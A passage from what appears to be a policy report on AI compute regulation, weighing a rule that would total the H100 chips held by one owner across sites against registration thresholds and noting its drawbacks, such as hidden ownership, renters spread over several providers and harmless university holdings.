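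A regulator may find it hard to tell whether two sites are linked, so it could also add up all the chips that belong to one owner. Suppose a company has five sites with 700 H100s each. Each site is below the American trigger of 758, but together they have 3,500 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Under an owner-based rule, the company would have to register whether or not it had connected the sites.

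Such a rule depends on knowing who controls each company, which the Megaspeed case shows can be difficult. It would also miss a developer that rents from several unrelated companies, so the regulator would need a separate total for each customer. And it would cover some harmless owners. A university whose 50 departments each own 20 H100s would have to register 1,000 chips, even if the departments have never shared them.
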